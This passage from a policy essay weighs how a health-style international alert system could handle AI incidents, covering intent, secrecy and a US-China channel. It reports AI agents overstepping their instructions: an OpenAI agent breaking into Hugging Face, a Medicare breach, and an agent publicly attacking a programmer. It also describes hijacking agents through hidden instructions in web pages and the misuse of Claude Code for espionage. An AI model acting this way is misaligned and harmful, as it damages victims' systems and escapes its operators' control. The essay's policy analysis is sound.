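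The dispute continued after the vote. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)* reproduces the note of 17 January 2007 in which the United States accepted the rules subject to three "understandings". Under the first, countries must notify WHO of potential emergencies whether the release is natural, accidental or deliberate. Iran objected on 15 June, replying that most of the negotiating states had "categorically rejected" writing this interpretation into the rules, because they wanted to avoid confusion about their duties and overlap with other organisations.

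The American reading fits the text better, and Fidler reaches the same conclusion. Iran may be right that most states refused to include the words, although it was a party to the dispute and its note gives no count. But states can refuse an explicit clause without excluding deliberate releases, as the South American position shows. An AI treaty could avoid this ambiguity with one sentence. Truby's definition of an AI emergency already covers how people use AI as well as how it fails.

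### What an adversary can do with an alert

A human attacker might change their behaviour in response to an alert, which the virus in Ituri did not do when WHO announced the outbreak. The attacker could also plan around the alert system from the start.

An attacker can choose when to act, such as on a weekend when many offices have few staff. The Slammer worm appeared on a Saturday, though that may have been chance. Someone who knows that governments have 24 hours to send a notice could aim to finish in 20, or attack several countries at once so that each treats the event as local. An attacker can also avoid causing symptoms. Health surveillance relies on sick people eventually going to a clinic, but a company may never notice that someone has copied its data.

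The attacker may read the alert. An alert sent to every government will be hard to keep from an attacker who works for one of them. If it lists three suspicious network addresses and the attacker is using five, the attacker learns which two are still safe to use. The attacker could then erase evidence, or hurry to do as much damage as possible before defenders act.

Some parts of an alert become less useful when the attacker can read it, but not all. Once an organisation has closed a security hole or replaced a stolen password, it doesn't matter much if the attacker reads about it. Details of how the intrusion was detected are more sensitive, because the attacker can use them to avoid detection next time.

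An adversary could also cause false alarms. Suppose an AI contact point receives 20 alerts a year and half of them are genuine. If an adversary adds 80 convincing fakes, only 10% are genuine, and the staff will be slower to act on the next one. Faking an outbreak is difficult because a laboratory can test samples from the patients. Computer logs are easier to forge, and a forger could plant traces that point to another country's model. Checking the sender's identity would stop the crudest fakes, but it wouldn't stop someone from provoking a real alarm, for example by sending a chatbot thousands of questions about nerve agents so that its developer files an honest report while the real attack happens elsewhere.

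Investigators may also want silence while potential victims need a warning. Police or intelligence officers who have found an intruder often prefer to keep watching, because if they act too soon they may miss other ways in or lose the chance to identify who is responsible. But if the intruder breaks into two new organisations a day, five days of watching means ten more break-ins, so investigators need good grounds to expect that waiting will prevent more harm than that. The two aims don't always conflict. Hugging Face announced the July attack only days after ending the intrusion, and had already gone to law enforcement by then.

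### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a deliberate campaign that shows how awkward it can be to choose whom to notify. According to Gomez and colleagues, a state-sponsored group with links to China, known as GTG-1002, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside its own control software to speed up espionage against critical national infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

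The case met the study's criteria for escalation, but Gomez and colleagues were testing how to classify it. They don't record whom Anthropic told first or how long the victims waited to be told, so the result doesn't show that a warning reached anyone in time.

A treaty modelled on the IHR would have been poorly suited to this incident, because a government that sponsors an attack has strong reasons not to report it. The first report would have had to come from Anthropic, the American government or a victim. If the international body had then forwarded it to every member, China would have learned what investigators knew about hackers it may have been sponsoring. Public health has no close equivalent, because even if a government hides an outbreak, telling it what WHO knows does not help the disease spread.

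Publication probably gave away less than one might expect, because the group presumably knew it had been discovered once Anthropic disrupted its work. The more sensitive details were how Anthropic had recognised the activity and how much of it the company had seen. With those details, the group could have disguised its next attempt or moved to an open-weight model that no developer monitors. Other groups could also have learned that the method was worth copying.

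The same details could have helped defenders. Other developers could have looked for similar control software among their customers, and infrastructure operators could have searched for intruders. This is an argument for giving defenders the details privately before publishing a shorter account.

### An agent that nobody told to attack

The American understanding of 2007 listed natural, accidental and deliberate releases. An AI agent that acts against its instructions when no human intended any harm fits none of these well. OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare breach to research medical spending, and nobody at the company had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

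"Accident" describes the human side of these incidents accurately, since nobody meant them to happen, but it describes the agents' behaviour badly. When an engineer closes a valve on a leaking chemical tank, the chemical doesn't search for another way out. A blocked agent may try another password or server, and if it has internet access it may even find a public alert about itself. Some precautions against human adversaries therefore make sense even when there is no human adversary.

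The organisation under attack may be unable to tell whether someone caused the incident on purpose. In either case it sees rapid commands, stolen passwords and connections from unfamiliar addresses. In both the GTG-1002 and OpenAI incidents, AI agents broke into other people's systems. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them is in the agent's instructions, its records of its own reasoning and the identity of the account holder, all of which the developer or operator holds. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it didn't know whose system was responsible.

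Researchers can easily classify an incident before they have enough evidence. Gomez and colleagues class a coding agent's public attack on a programmer as "strategic misalignment", under loss of control, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. Without knowing who the operator was, nobody can rule out that a person told the agent to attack the programmer.

Sometimes it is hard to classify an incident as deliberate or accidental, even with full records. An outsider can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, in which case the attack is deliberate but the operator is innocent. An operator can give an agent a goal and deliberately avoid asking how it achieves it. A government caught spying could also claim that an agent had acted on its own, which would be hard to disprove without the agent's logs.

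A wrong guess about the cause can do harm in either direction. If officials mistake a rogue agent for a foreign attack, they may accuse another state, or keep the matter secret from the developer who could switch the agent off. If they mistake an attack for a malfunction, they may shut down one model and relax while the attacker carries on with another. Before they know the cause, responders can replace stolen passwords, disconnect the affected systems and preserve the logs, which are sensible steps in either case.

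### Should intent decide whether to notify?

Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected intent as a criterion for escalating incidents. They argue that it isn't necessary for that decision and that assessors can rarely determine it when they first sort incidents. They add that the IHR apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

The second argument is the strongest, but the ten test incidents offer it little support. Most of them were clearly deliberate, and those responsible included spies, people making sexualised images and a Russian intelligence service. However, the study used accounts written after the facts had come out. Hugging Face's experience is better evidence because it shows what a victim knew during the first few days. A rule that required proof of intent before any notice would have kept the company silent when its warning was most useful.

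The study's reading of the IHR text is sound, but the precedent is less settled than the study's brief mention suggests. The states that wrote the rules argued over this reading, and Iran formally rejected it.

Intent affects how much future harm to expect from an incident, so the claim that it is unnecessary goes too far. Suppose a company finds its customer database open to the internet, but nobody has copied anything. If an employee opened it by mistake, the company can close it, and other countries may have little to worry about. The harm so far is the same if someone opened it deliberately, but that person may be doing the same elsewhere and will probably try again. Intent matters most in near misses, where there is little or no actual harm to measure. The ricin case in the study, for example, would have involved little more than a doctor who knew some toxicology if not for the alleged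 intention to poison people.

Under a one-way rule, suspicion of a deliberate act could be enough to make a borderline incident notifiable, but the absence of suspicion would never excuse a reporter from notifying a serious one. Reporters would not need proof. They could answer "suspected", "not suspected" or "can't tell", and change the answer later. Under the EU's NIS2 rules, organisations are already asked in the first 24 hours whether they suspect a malicious act, so it is practical to ask before a firm answer is available.

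The rule can be manipulated. If ticking "suspected" brings faster help, some reporters will tick it too readily. Others may avoid it because it sounds like an accusation against a powerful government. Keeping the answer confidential, and separate from any statement about who was responsible, would reduce both the appeal and the risk of ticking the box.

### Who gets the notice, and what it leaves out

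Intent matters more once somebody has decided to send a notice. The following scheme is one way to use intent, assuming that every notice includes the basic protective steps, such as fixing a specific flaw.

| What the reporter suspects | Who should hear first | What the first notice can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake or malfunction | The developer, the victims and users of the same system | Personal data and trade secrets |
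| A human attacker | The victims, the police or cyber agency, and developers whose models the attacker may be using | Detection methods, the suspect's identity and the names of victims who are still exposed |
| An agent acting against instructions | The developer and whoever runs the computers, then the victims | Working passwords and any detail that would help the agent avoid a shutdown |
| Can't tell | The victims, a cyber agency and all likely developers | The same details as for a human attacker, until the picture is clearer |

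The situation in the last row will probably be the most common at first. The guidance there is cautious about details because a body can publish them later but can't take them back. It still includes the developers, since leaving them out could delay the one action that would stop a rogue agent.

A suspected state sponsor is the hardest recipient to handle. Removing a country from the mailing list means accusing it on early evidence, and it may learn of its exclusion from an ally. The body could instead send every country the same short notice at the same time, listing only the protective steps, and send the technical details directly to those who need them. The suspected sponsor would learn that somebody had noticed something, but not how. Its hospitals and power companies, which may be running the same vulnerable software, would also receive the warning.

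The body should also not decide who is guilty. Fidler thinks the IHR keep WHO out of that question by limiting it to the public health side of a suspected release, while the UN Security Council remains free to deal with the security side. An AI body could likewise describe what happened and what to fix, and leave attribution to police, intelligence agencies and governments. These tasks would be harder to separate than in health, where doctors can treat a patient without knowing who released the germ. Knowing which group is behind an intrusion often helps defenders predict its next move, so some of the most useful technical advice would contain a strong hint about the culprit.

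Any power to withhold information needs a limit, because an agency can nearly always find a reason to wait another week. The chair's draft of 2005 would have allowed a state's "security and law enforcement requirements" to restrict what it shared, with no deadline and no one to check the claim. An AI treaty could allow investigators to delay the technical details for, say, 72 hours, and require an official outside the investigation to approve any extension. The protective steps would go out regardless. Secrecy should also end early if the story leaks, because the attacker then already knows and continued silence mainly keeps the victims uninformed. WHO's draft let the organisation inform the public about an event it had already shared with states if other information was circulating and people needed an authoritative account.

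## Can states warn each other about capabilities they keep secret?

Police who withhold details of an attack are usually protecting an investigation, which eventually ends. A government may also want to protect a capability it hopes to keep for years, and a useful warning could reveal part of it.

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model that finds a way to take over a pump controller used by water companies in thirty countries. During the test, an agent built on the model accidentally gets into two real waterworks abroad. The American government would want water companies everywhere to protect themselves. But it may also see the model's skill at finding such flaws as a military advantage, and not want China to learn how good the model is.

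### What a warning gives away

A full report of this incident would help a rival by showing what the model can do and how the developer tests for dangerous skills. It would also name a vulnerable product, which anyone could attack until the owners fixed it. If the government had learned of the break-in by monitoring a foreign network, the report could also reveal what it was watching. A government might accept some of these disclosures and refuse others, so whether it warns other states depends largely on which details the warning needs.

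Governments sometimes have similar reasons to hide a disease. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat because the truth would have exposed a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had agreed by treaty not to have. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

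Samples from natural outbreaks can be sensitive too. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu from WHO, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 American biosecurity advisers asked two research teams to omit from their papers the mutations that let H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The advisers changed their minds in March 2012, after the teams had revised the papers, but their first request shows that people already try to publish warnings without the details needed to recreate the threat.

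Disease and AI therefore differ only in degree, although the difference is large. Most outbreaks have nothing to do with a weapons programme, and once a virus crosses a border, other states can take samples from their own patients. A rival can't obtain an unreleased model this way. Governments also most want to keep their most capable models secret, so the conflict between secrecy and warning seen in Sverdlovsk could be fairly common in AI.

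But many AI incidents involve no such secret. The agent in the Medicare breach ran commands through a badly protected public web page, and China probably learned very little about American technology from that. A warning about an open-weight model also reveals less than one about an unreleased model, because rivals can already download and test the open-weight model.

### Secrecy in the health rules

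When the United States accepted the IHR in 2007, one of its three "understandings" limited its Article 9 duty to report risks abroad "as far as practicable". According to the note in the Dutch Treaty Database, the United States would not consider a notification "practical" if it undermined the ability of American armed forces to operate effectively in pursuit of national security interests. For example, news of an outbreak at an overseas base might reveal that a unit could not fight.

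Iran rejected this reading too. It accused the United States of putting national interests above its treaty obligations, and said an exemption for American forces abroad was especially hard to accept because their operations could affect public health. It said most states had "strongly rejected" such an exclusion during the negotiations, again without giving a count. It also said it did not consider the understanding legally binding.

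On its face, the American statement applies only to Article 9. The duty in Article 6 to report events on a state's own territory has no such exception, so the United States would still have to notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak at a base in Texas.

A similar exception would do more damage in an AI treaty. An expanded Article 9 would cover cases like the Medicare breach, so a military exception would apply to the treaty's most important duty. Armed forces that use commercial models could also argue that almost any serious weakness in those models affects their operations.

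The IHR protect sensitive reports mainly through Article 11, which controls what WHO passes on. WHO must send states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But it has to hold back formal notifications, consultations about unclear events, and reports of imported or exported cases. At first it may use these only to verify and assess the event and to offer help. Unless the reporting state agrees to earlier release, WHO can't make them generally available to other states until at least one of these conditions applies:

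- the Director-General has determined that the event is an international emergency;
- WHO has confirmed international spread;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- travel or trade that the event may affect requires immediate international control measures.

WHO must consult the state where the event is happening before sharing the information, but the state has no veto. The final text also kept the 2005 draft's rule on when WHO may inform the public.

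Article 45 protects patients by requiring states to keep information that identifies a person confidential and process it anonymously, as their national law requires. States may disclose personal data where this is essential for managing a health risk, but should use no more than they need. Uganda could therefore report that a man had died in a private hospital in Kampala without giving his name. The article does not protect a government's military secrets.

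For AI, the main weakness of Article 11 is that its protection can end when an event becomes international. In the waterworks example, the American government would know from the start that every other member could soon receive whatever it had written, so it would probably write very little. As with deliberate attacks, separating protective steps from technical details would help, provided details about the model could stay confidential even after the incident had spread.

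### Models as security assets

Governments already control who can examine frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving early access to their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It lifted the block on 11 October. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and if even its access for safety testing depended on political approval in Washington, a Chinese official should expect to see much less.

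After his September summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more. On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met again, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

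There is less evidence about Chinese policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. This is an American negotiator's impression of the other side and deserves some caution. If he is right, Beijing has a new reason to want warnings about open models, and perhaps to stop publishing the best ones.

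Proposals for reporting within a single country could sharpen the conflict between keeping capabilities secret and warning other states. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, explaining why it is safe enough. The agency that received their incident reports would also help change their safety and security procedures. But a national security agency would have strong reasons to keep the reports from other countries, so an international system would need a separate duty to share at least the protective advice.

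### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China tried talking about AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials.

Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September 2026, after weekend talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. He wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal did not include chip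 export controls. China's official news agency, Xinhua, called the talks "frank, in-depth and constructive" but announced no agreement on a mechanism, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

Within a week, both governments said they had agreed. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant part. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the two texts with the original proposal.

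| | US proposal | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | An AI dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | Not stated | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents covered | Threats to national security | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Status of the channel | Proposed | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |

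The difference in names is probably harmless. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

The missing definition is a bigger problem. The proposal had a rough threshold, although a government would have had to judge whether an incident threatened the other country's security. Neither official text includes that threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two statements also set no deadline, name no office to receive messages, and do not specify whether either side may share the other's information with anyone else.

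The agreement may have been less complete than the September texts suggest. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future US proposal. The News International's account of the same interview with Bessent suggests that he expected Beijing to agree. The leaders may have approved the idea but left their officials to negotiate how it would work.

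Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was operational.

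Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported afterwards that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It remained unclear from these statements whether either government could yet use the incident channel.

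Even a working channel would have limits. Suppose an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital. In a quick call, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was unintentional and that the company was shutting the agents down, which might prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to know whose agents they were, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to identify its own. Beijing would also have to believe the caller. Evidence such as a rapid shutdown at an announced time would make the call more convincing without revealing much about the model.

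### What other countries lose

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A 1971 American-Soviet agreement may be a better model. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The published texts on AI contain neither a trigger for reporting nor a duty to report.

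A private line between two governments suits rivals who need to prevent a misunderstanding. They can agree on it quickly, and each may say more when only one other government is listening. Since the leading developers are American and Chinese, the two governments could also warn each other about a large share of the most dangerous incidents without waiting for nearly 200 states to ratify a treaty.

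But neither of them would have to warn anyone else. In the Medicare case, an American official could have called Beijing on 13 August and met every obligation without warning Australia. The private line would have been even less suitable for the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. Washington could have used it to talk to the government that investigators suspected of sponsoring the hackers, without telling the countries whose infrastructure the hackers had attacked.

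Countries outside the arrangement would also have no say in what counted as an incident. If an open Chinese model helped criminals attack companies in Brazil and Kenya, the Brazilian and Kenyan governments would have good evidence about the harm but no access to the channel. The two powers might agree to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and outsiders would have no way to learn that there had been a warning.

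Other countries couldn't easily fill the gap with their own private lines. Linking every pair of the IHR's 197 parties would take 19,306 lines (197 × 196 ÷ 2), while linking each party to a single international body would take only 197. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for such a body, which would oversee containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public.

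The American government is unlikely to support anything that looks like global control. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A less ambitious remedy would add a clause to the existing arrangement. Whenever either country reported an incident that endangered other countries, it would also have to send them a short protective notice. The two powers could keep their detailed exchange private and would not need a new organisation.

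### Military accidents in the nuclear convention

States have already negotiated a duty to warn each other about accidents involving a technology with military secrets. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge that accident until two days after it happened, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

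The convention applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention's list of facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems broad enough to cover the reactor in a military submarine.

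The list doesn't include nuclear weapons, but under Article 3 states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty doesn't cover. The five recognised nuclear powers have said they intend to do so for accidents involving weapons. This compromise kept those states in the treaty, but it lets the government with the most to hide decide whether to report some of the most sensitive accidents.

The convention's list of required information is more useful for AI. A state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, and the cause where it is relevant to the release across borders. It must also describe the radioactive material, the weather that could carry it, and the protective measures it has taken or planned. Neighbours need these facts to decide whether to keep children indoors or stop selling milk, but they don't need to know how fast a submarine can travel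 or how its reactor works. The notifying state can also supply some of the information in confidence.

An AI treaty could base the duty to notify on the same kind of effect. If a model endangered computers, infrastructure or people in another country, the government responsible for the model would have to send a protective notice, even if its armed forces had been running it. Reporting could remain voluntary for failures that stayed inside a military network. Some governments would probably still demand an exception for military systems, and negotiators might have to accept one to get them to sign. The negotiators should at least resist wording as loose as the American understanding of 2007.

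Radiation makes the nuclear bargain easier to enforce, because a neighbour's instruments can detect a release that a government hasn't reported. An intrusion into a waterworks may leave traces, but the victim may never look for them or be able to link them to a particular country. A government could therefore break a duty to report AI incidents with less risk of getting caught.

### Fixing a flaw before explaining it

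Software companies and security researchers face a smaller version of the same conflict. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker prepares a fix. They agree on when to publish, often after about 90 days, and can withhold a full explanation until most users have had time to install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the two sides may publish basic protective advice much sooner.

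The process works because users can protect themselves without understanding the attack. An official at a waterworks needs to know which update to install, but not how someone found the flaw or how to exploit it. The government that found the flaw can also stay anonymous by reporting it to the manufacturer, which would then issue an ordinary security update.

Intelligence agencies complicate this arrangement when they want to keep a flaw for their own use. America's National Security Agency reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after learning that its hacking tool might have leaked. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The fix protected owners who installed it, and they didn't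 have to learn anything about American spying to install it. But years of secrecy had delayed the warning, and many owners still hadn't installed the fix when the worm arrived.

AI may make this kind of secrecy less worthwhile. If the chance that a rival finds the same flaw is 2% a month, the chance that one finds it within a year is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). If better models raised the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance would be about 93%. These numbers are illustrative, but a flaw that was worth hiding when few people could find it might be worth reporting once many models can. The case against hiding the model itself is weaker, because one government may be well ahead of its rivals for a year or more.

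An update can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the manufacturer changed, then attack owners who are slow to install the new one. Water companies often can't update a controller until they can safely stop the pumps. A good notice would therefore include a temporary measure, such as disconnecting remote access, for the days or weeks before they install the update.

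### A notice with the secret left out

In the waterworks example, the American government could use a short form that its security agencies had approved in advance. The form might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An office that answers at all hours, with a reference number | That the government knows about the problem |
| What is at risk | One make of pump controller, with software older than version 4.2 | That the product has a flaw |
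| What to do now | Disconnect remote access, install version 4.2, change operators' passwords | Roughly where the flaw is, by comparing versions |
| Possible effect | An intruder could stop the pumps or change the water pressure | Very little |
| Signs to look for | An unfamiliar operator account created between 3 and 5 May | Some of the traces that investigators found |
| Current status | The known source has stopped; others may know the flaw | That the sender can see or control the source |
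| Certainty | Probable; next update within 24 hours | Very little |

The form omits the names of the model and its developer, the instructions the agent received, the steps it took, how long the attack took, how the model scored in tests, and how the government found out. A water company in Portugal could still follow all the advice on the form. A rival would learn about one flaw in one product, but not whether a person or a machine had found it.

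Officials could decide what belongs on such a form by asking whether the recipient would act differently without a detail, and whether a rival could use it to reproduce the capability. The form should clearly include the software version and leave out the agent's instructions. The signs of intrusion are harder to judge, so the sender could share them only with organisations that use the controller.

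If a warning leaves out the role of AI, recipients may not know that agents could attack hundreds of waterworks at once, and they might be slower to call in extra staff or switch to manual control. The form could include another field for whether to expect large-scale automated attacks, and a rival would learn little about a particular model from it. But an international body that received only these forms would struggle to notice that the same model had caused several incidents. The sender could give each model a random code, so that the body could link notices about the same model without learning its name.

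Even a carefully written warning reveals that somebody was watching. If it arrives an hour after a secret intrusion, the intruder can guess that the sender saw the intrusion. Sending the warning through the manufacturer or an international body would hide the sender, especially if the same route also carried many routine warnings about flaws that people had found. The intermediary would have to check each warning before passing it on, because anonymous warnings are easier to fake.

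This approach works only if a state can give protective advice without revealing the secret. That is often possible with cyberattacks, where a fix or a new password helps whoever the attacker is. It is much harder if a model has worked out how to make a dangerous pathogen. The most useful warning might be a list of genetic sequences that synthetic DNA companies should refuse to make, but that list would help reveal how to make the pathogen. Software that checks orders against an encrypted list could help if the companies had already installed it. Otherwise, the government could tell health ministries to watch for unusual illness and prepare their laboratories, which is limited advice but reveals very little.

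## Do the differences defeat an alert system or change its design?

A government can warn others about a vulnerable pump controller without revealing its own secrets, if it knows about the problem and has time to act. But several of the five differences could apply to the same incident. A company might keep quiet, its government might classify whatever it found out, and the attack might be over before anyone agreed that it was serious enough to report. A sceptic could therefore argue that a health-style alert system for AI would fail.

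### The case for defeat

The argument has four premises:

1. Those who know first gain least by reporting. The developer usually has the first evidence, and a report can bring it lawsuits, bad publicity and a delayed launch.
2. States will plead security. Once a government learns of a serious incident, it will treat the details as a secret.
3. Notice will come too late. Software can do its damage in minutes, and slower incidents often go unnoticed for months.
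4. Nobody can set a threshold. Without cases to count, governments can't agree in advance which incidents are serious enough to report.

If all four are true, an international body would hear mainly about old and minor incidents and never about the dangerous ones. To pass the defeat test, the sceptic has to show that this makes early warning impossible or useless.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no new security measures. No incident had happened yet, so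 nobody was hiding one, but a company that puts a release date ahead of its own employees' warnings would probably also find reasons to put off calling a regulator.

A legal duty to report would change the company's incentives, and so would a rule that lets employees go to the regulator themselves. Even in the United States, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, would create such a duty. It would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If Congress passed it, the American government would hear about many incidents that California's law leaves out. The first premise therefore defeats only a system that relies on voluntary reporting, and even under voluntary reporting, OpenAI did eventually email Services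 Australia.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, helps explain why the second premise is plausible. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both are reasons to expect no treaty that limits AI development or requires inspections. A notice that lists the software hospitals need to fix does neither, so the premise is much weaker when applied to notification.

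The differences still limit warnings about some incidents, and in the worst of these cases they make warning impossible. If the only useful advice would help someone make a pathogen, a government can't say much. If a government is determined to hide an incident, other states will learn of it only if a victim, a company or an employee tells them.

The third premise is right about the fastest attacks. It also holds for the WannaCry worm of 2017, which was slower than Slammer. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how British hospitals, companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally on the first day. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web domain, so a formal 24-hour notice arriving the next morning could have helped with repairs but not with containment. In most of the 2026 incidents, though, the delay came from nobody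 noticing, and a duty to search logs would shorten it.

The fourth premise rules out alerts only for ongoing conditions, such as psychological harm from chatbots, which need regular monitoring instead. Governments can list a few events that they must always report, such as the theft of a named model's weights, without counting anything.

### When the remedies get in each other's way

The sceptic can reply that testing the premises one at a time is too generous. Suppose that of 100 serious incidents, developers would report 60, governments would agree to pass on 70, a notice would be in time for 70, and 70 would fit an agreed threshold. If these conditions are independent, only about 21 incidents would meet all four (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21). If the same incidents tend to fail several conditions, as many as 60 could meet all four.

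The numbers are invented, but the real problems probably overlap. A secret military model, for example, is more likely than a chatbot to cause an incident that is hard to classify and that everyone involved wants to hide. The overlap raises the number of successful warnings, but the failures would include many of the worst incidents. Officials would have to remember that a month without warnings may not have been safe.

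The remedies also conflict, most clearly over speed and accuracy. A notice sent within hours will be wrong more often than one sent after three days. How much those errors matter depends on how the recipient responds. Acting makes sense when the chance that the warning is right, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital €1 million. If changing every password costs €2,000 and would prevent the break-in, the hospital should do it even if the warning has only a 1% chance of being right. Cutting all outside connections for a week would also prevent it but might cost €300,000, which makes sense only if that chance is above 30%. A staged notice would let the hospital change its passwords after the first message and wait for the second before disconnecting anything.

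If a government keeps the details of an incident secret from all but three allies, the other 190 or so countries can't use them. Sending everyone the protective steps and only a few recipients the details solves most of this, but a country that receives only the steps can't check whether they are justified. Someone it trusts could check on its behalf, but that takes time and requires the sender to reveal more to the checker. It is therefore hard for a notice to be fast, secret and well verified at once. In a real emergency, verification is probably the one to give up first, as long as the advice imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

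Leniency towards companies can also clash with enforcement. A developer will report sooner if the regulator promises not to use the report against it, but victims may need the same facts to sue. Lawmakers could protect the act of reporting while leaving the developer liable for the incident, although the developer's lawyers would still worry about what the report revealed.

Together, the four premises rule out three uses of an alert system: containing an attack as fast as Slammer, raising an alarm about a standing condition, and exposing an incident that everyone who knows about it is determined to hide. They don't rule out a system for the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face attack or the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but that system would have to look quite different from the IHR.

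### What to keep from the health system

The table goes through the seven functions of the health system in the order in which an outbreak reaches them.

| Function | In the health system | For AI | What forces the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Clinics notice unusual illness | Changed: developers must search their logs; victims, users and employees can also report | Incidents start inside companies |
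| Assess | Officials have 48 hours and use the Annex 2 test | Kept: the always-report list and the questions about serious and unusual events. Changed: "spread" becomes "could this happen elsewhere?" Dropped: the question about travel and trade | There are no cases to count |
| Notify | The state tells WHO within 24 hours of assessment | Changed: the developer tells its government and the victims within 24 hours of becoming aware; the government tells other states | Incidents start inside companies; network speed |
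| Verify | WHO takes up unofficial reports and asks the state about them | Kept, with one addition: the body can also ask developers to check their logs | Incidents start inside companies |
| Share | WHO holds back most formal notices at first | Changed: protective steps go to every state at once, and technical details to those who need them | Deliberate attackers; secret capabilities |
| Declare | The Director-General can declare an international emergency | Kept for rare cases. Dropped: any need to wait for a declaration before sharing | Network speed |
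| Respond | Health workers isolate patients; WHO gives non-binding advice | Kept: non-binding advice. Changed: developers shut down hosted models, and software makes narrow changes automatically | Network speed |

All seven functions carry over in some form. The earliest ones change most, with companies doing much of the work that clinics and health ministries do for outbreaks. Intent barely changes what counts as notifiable, but it affects who should receive the details.

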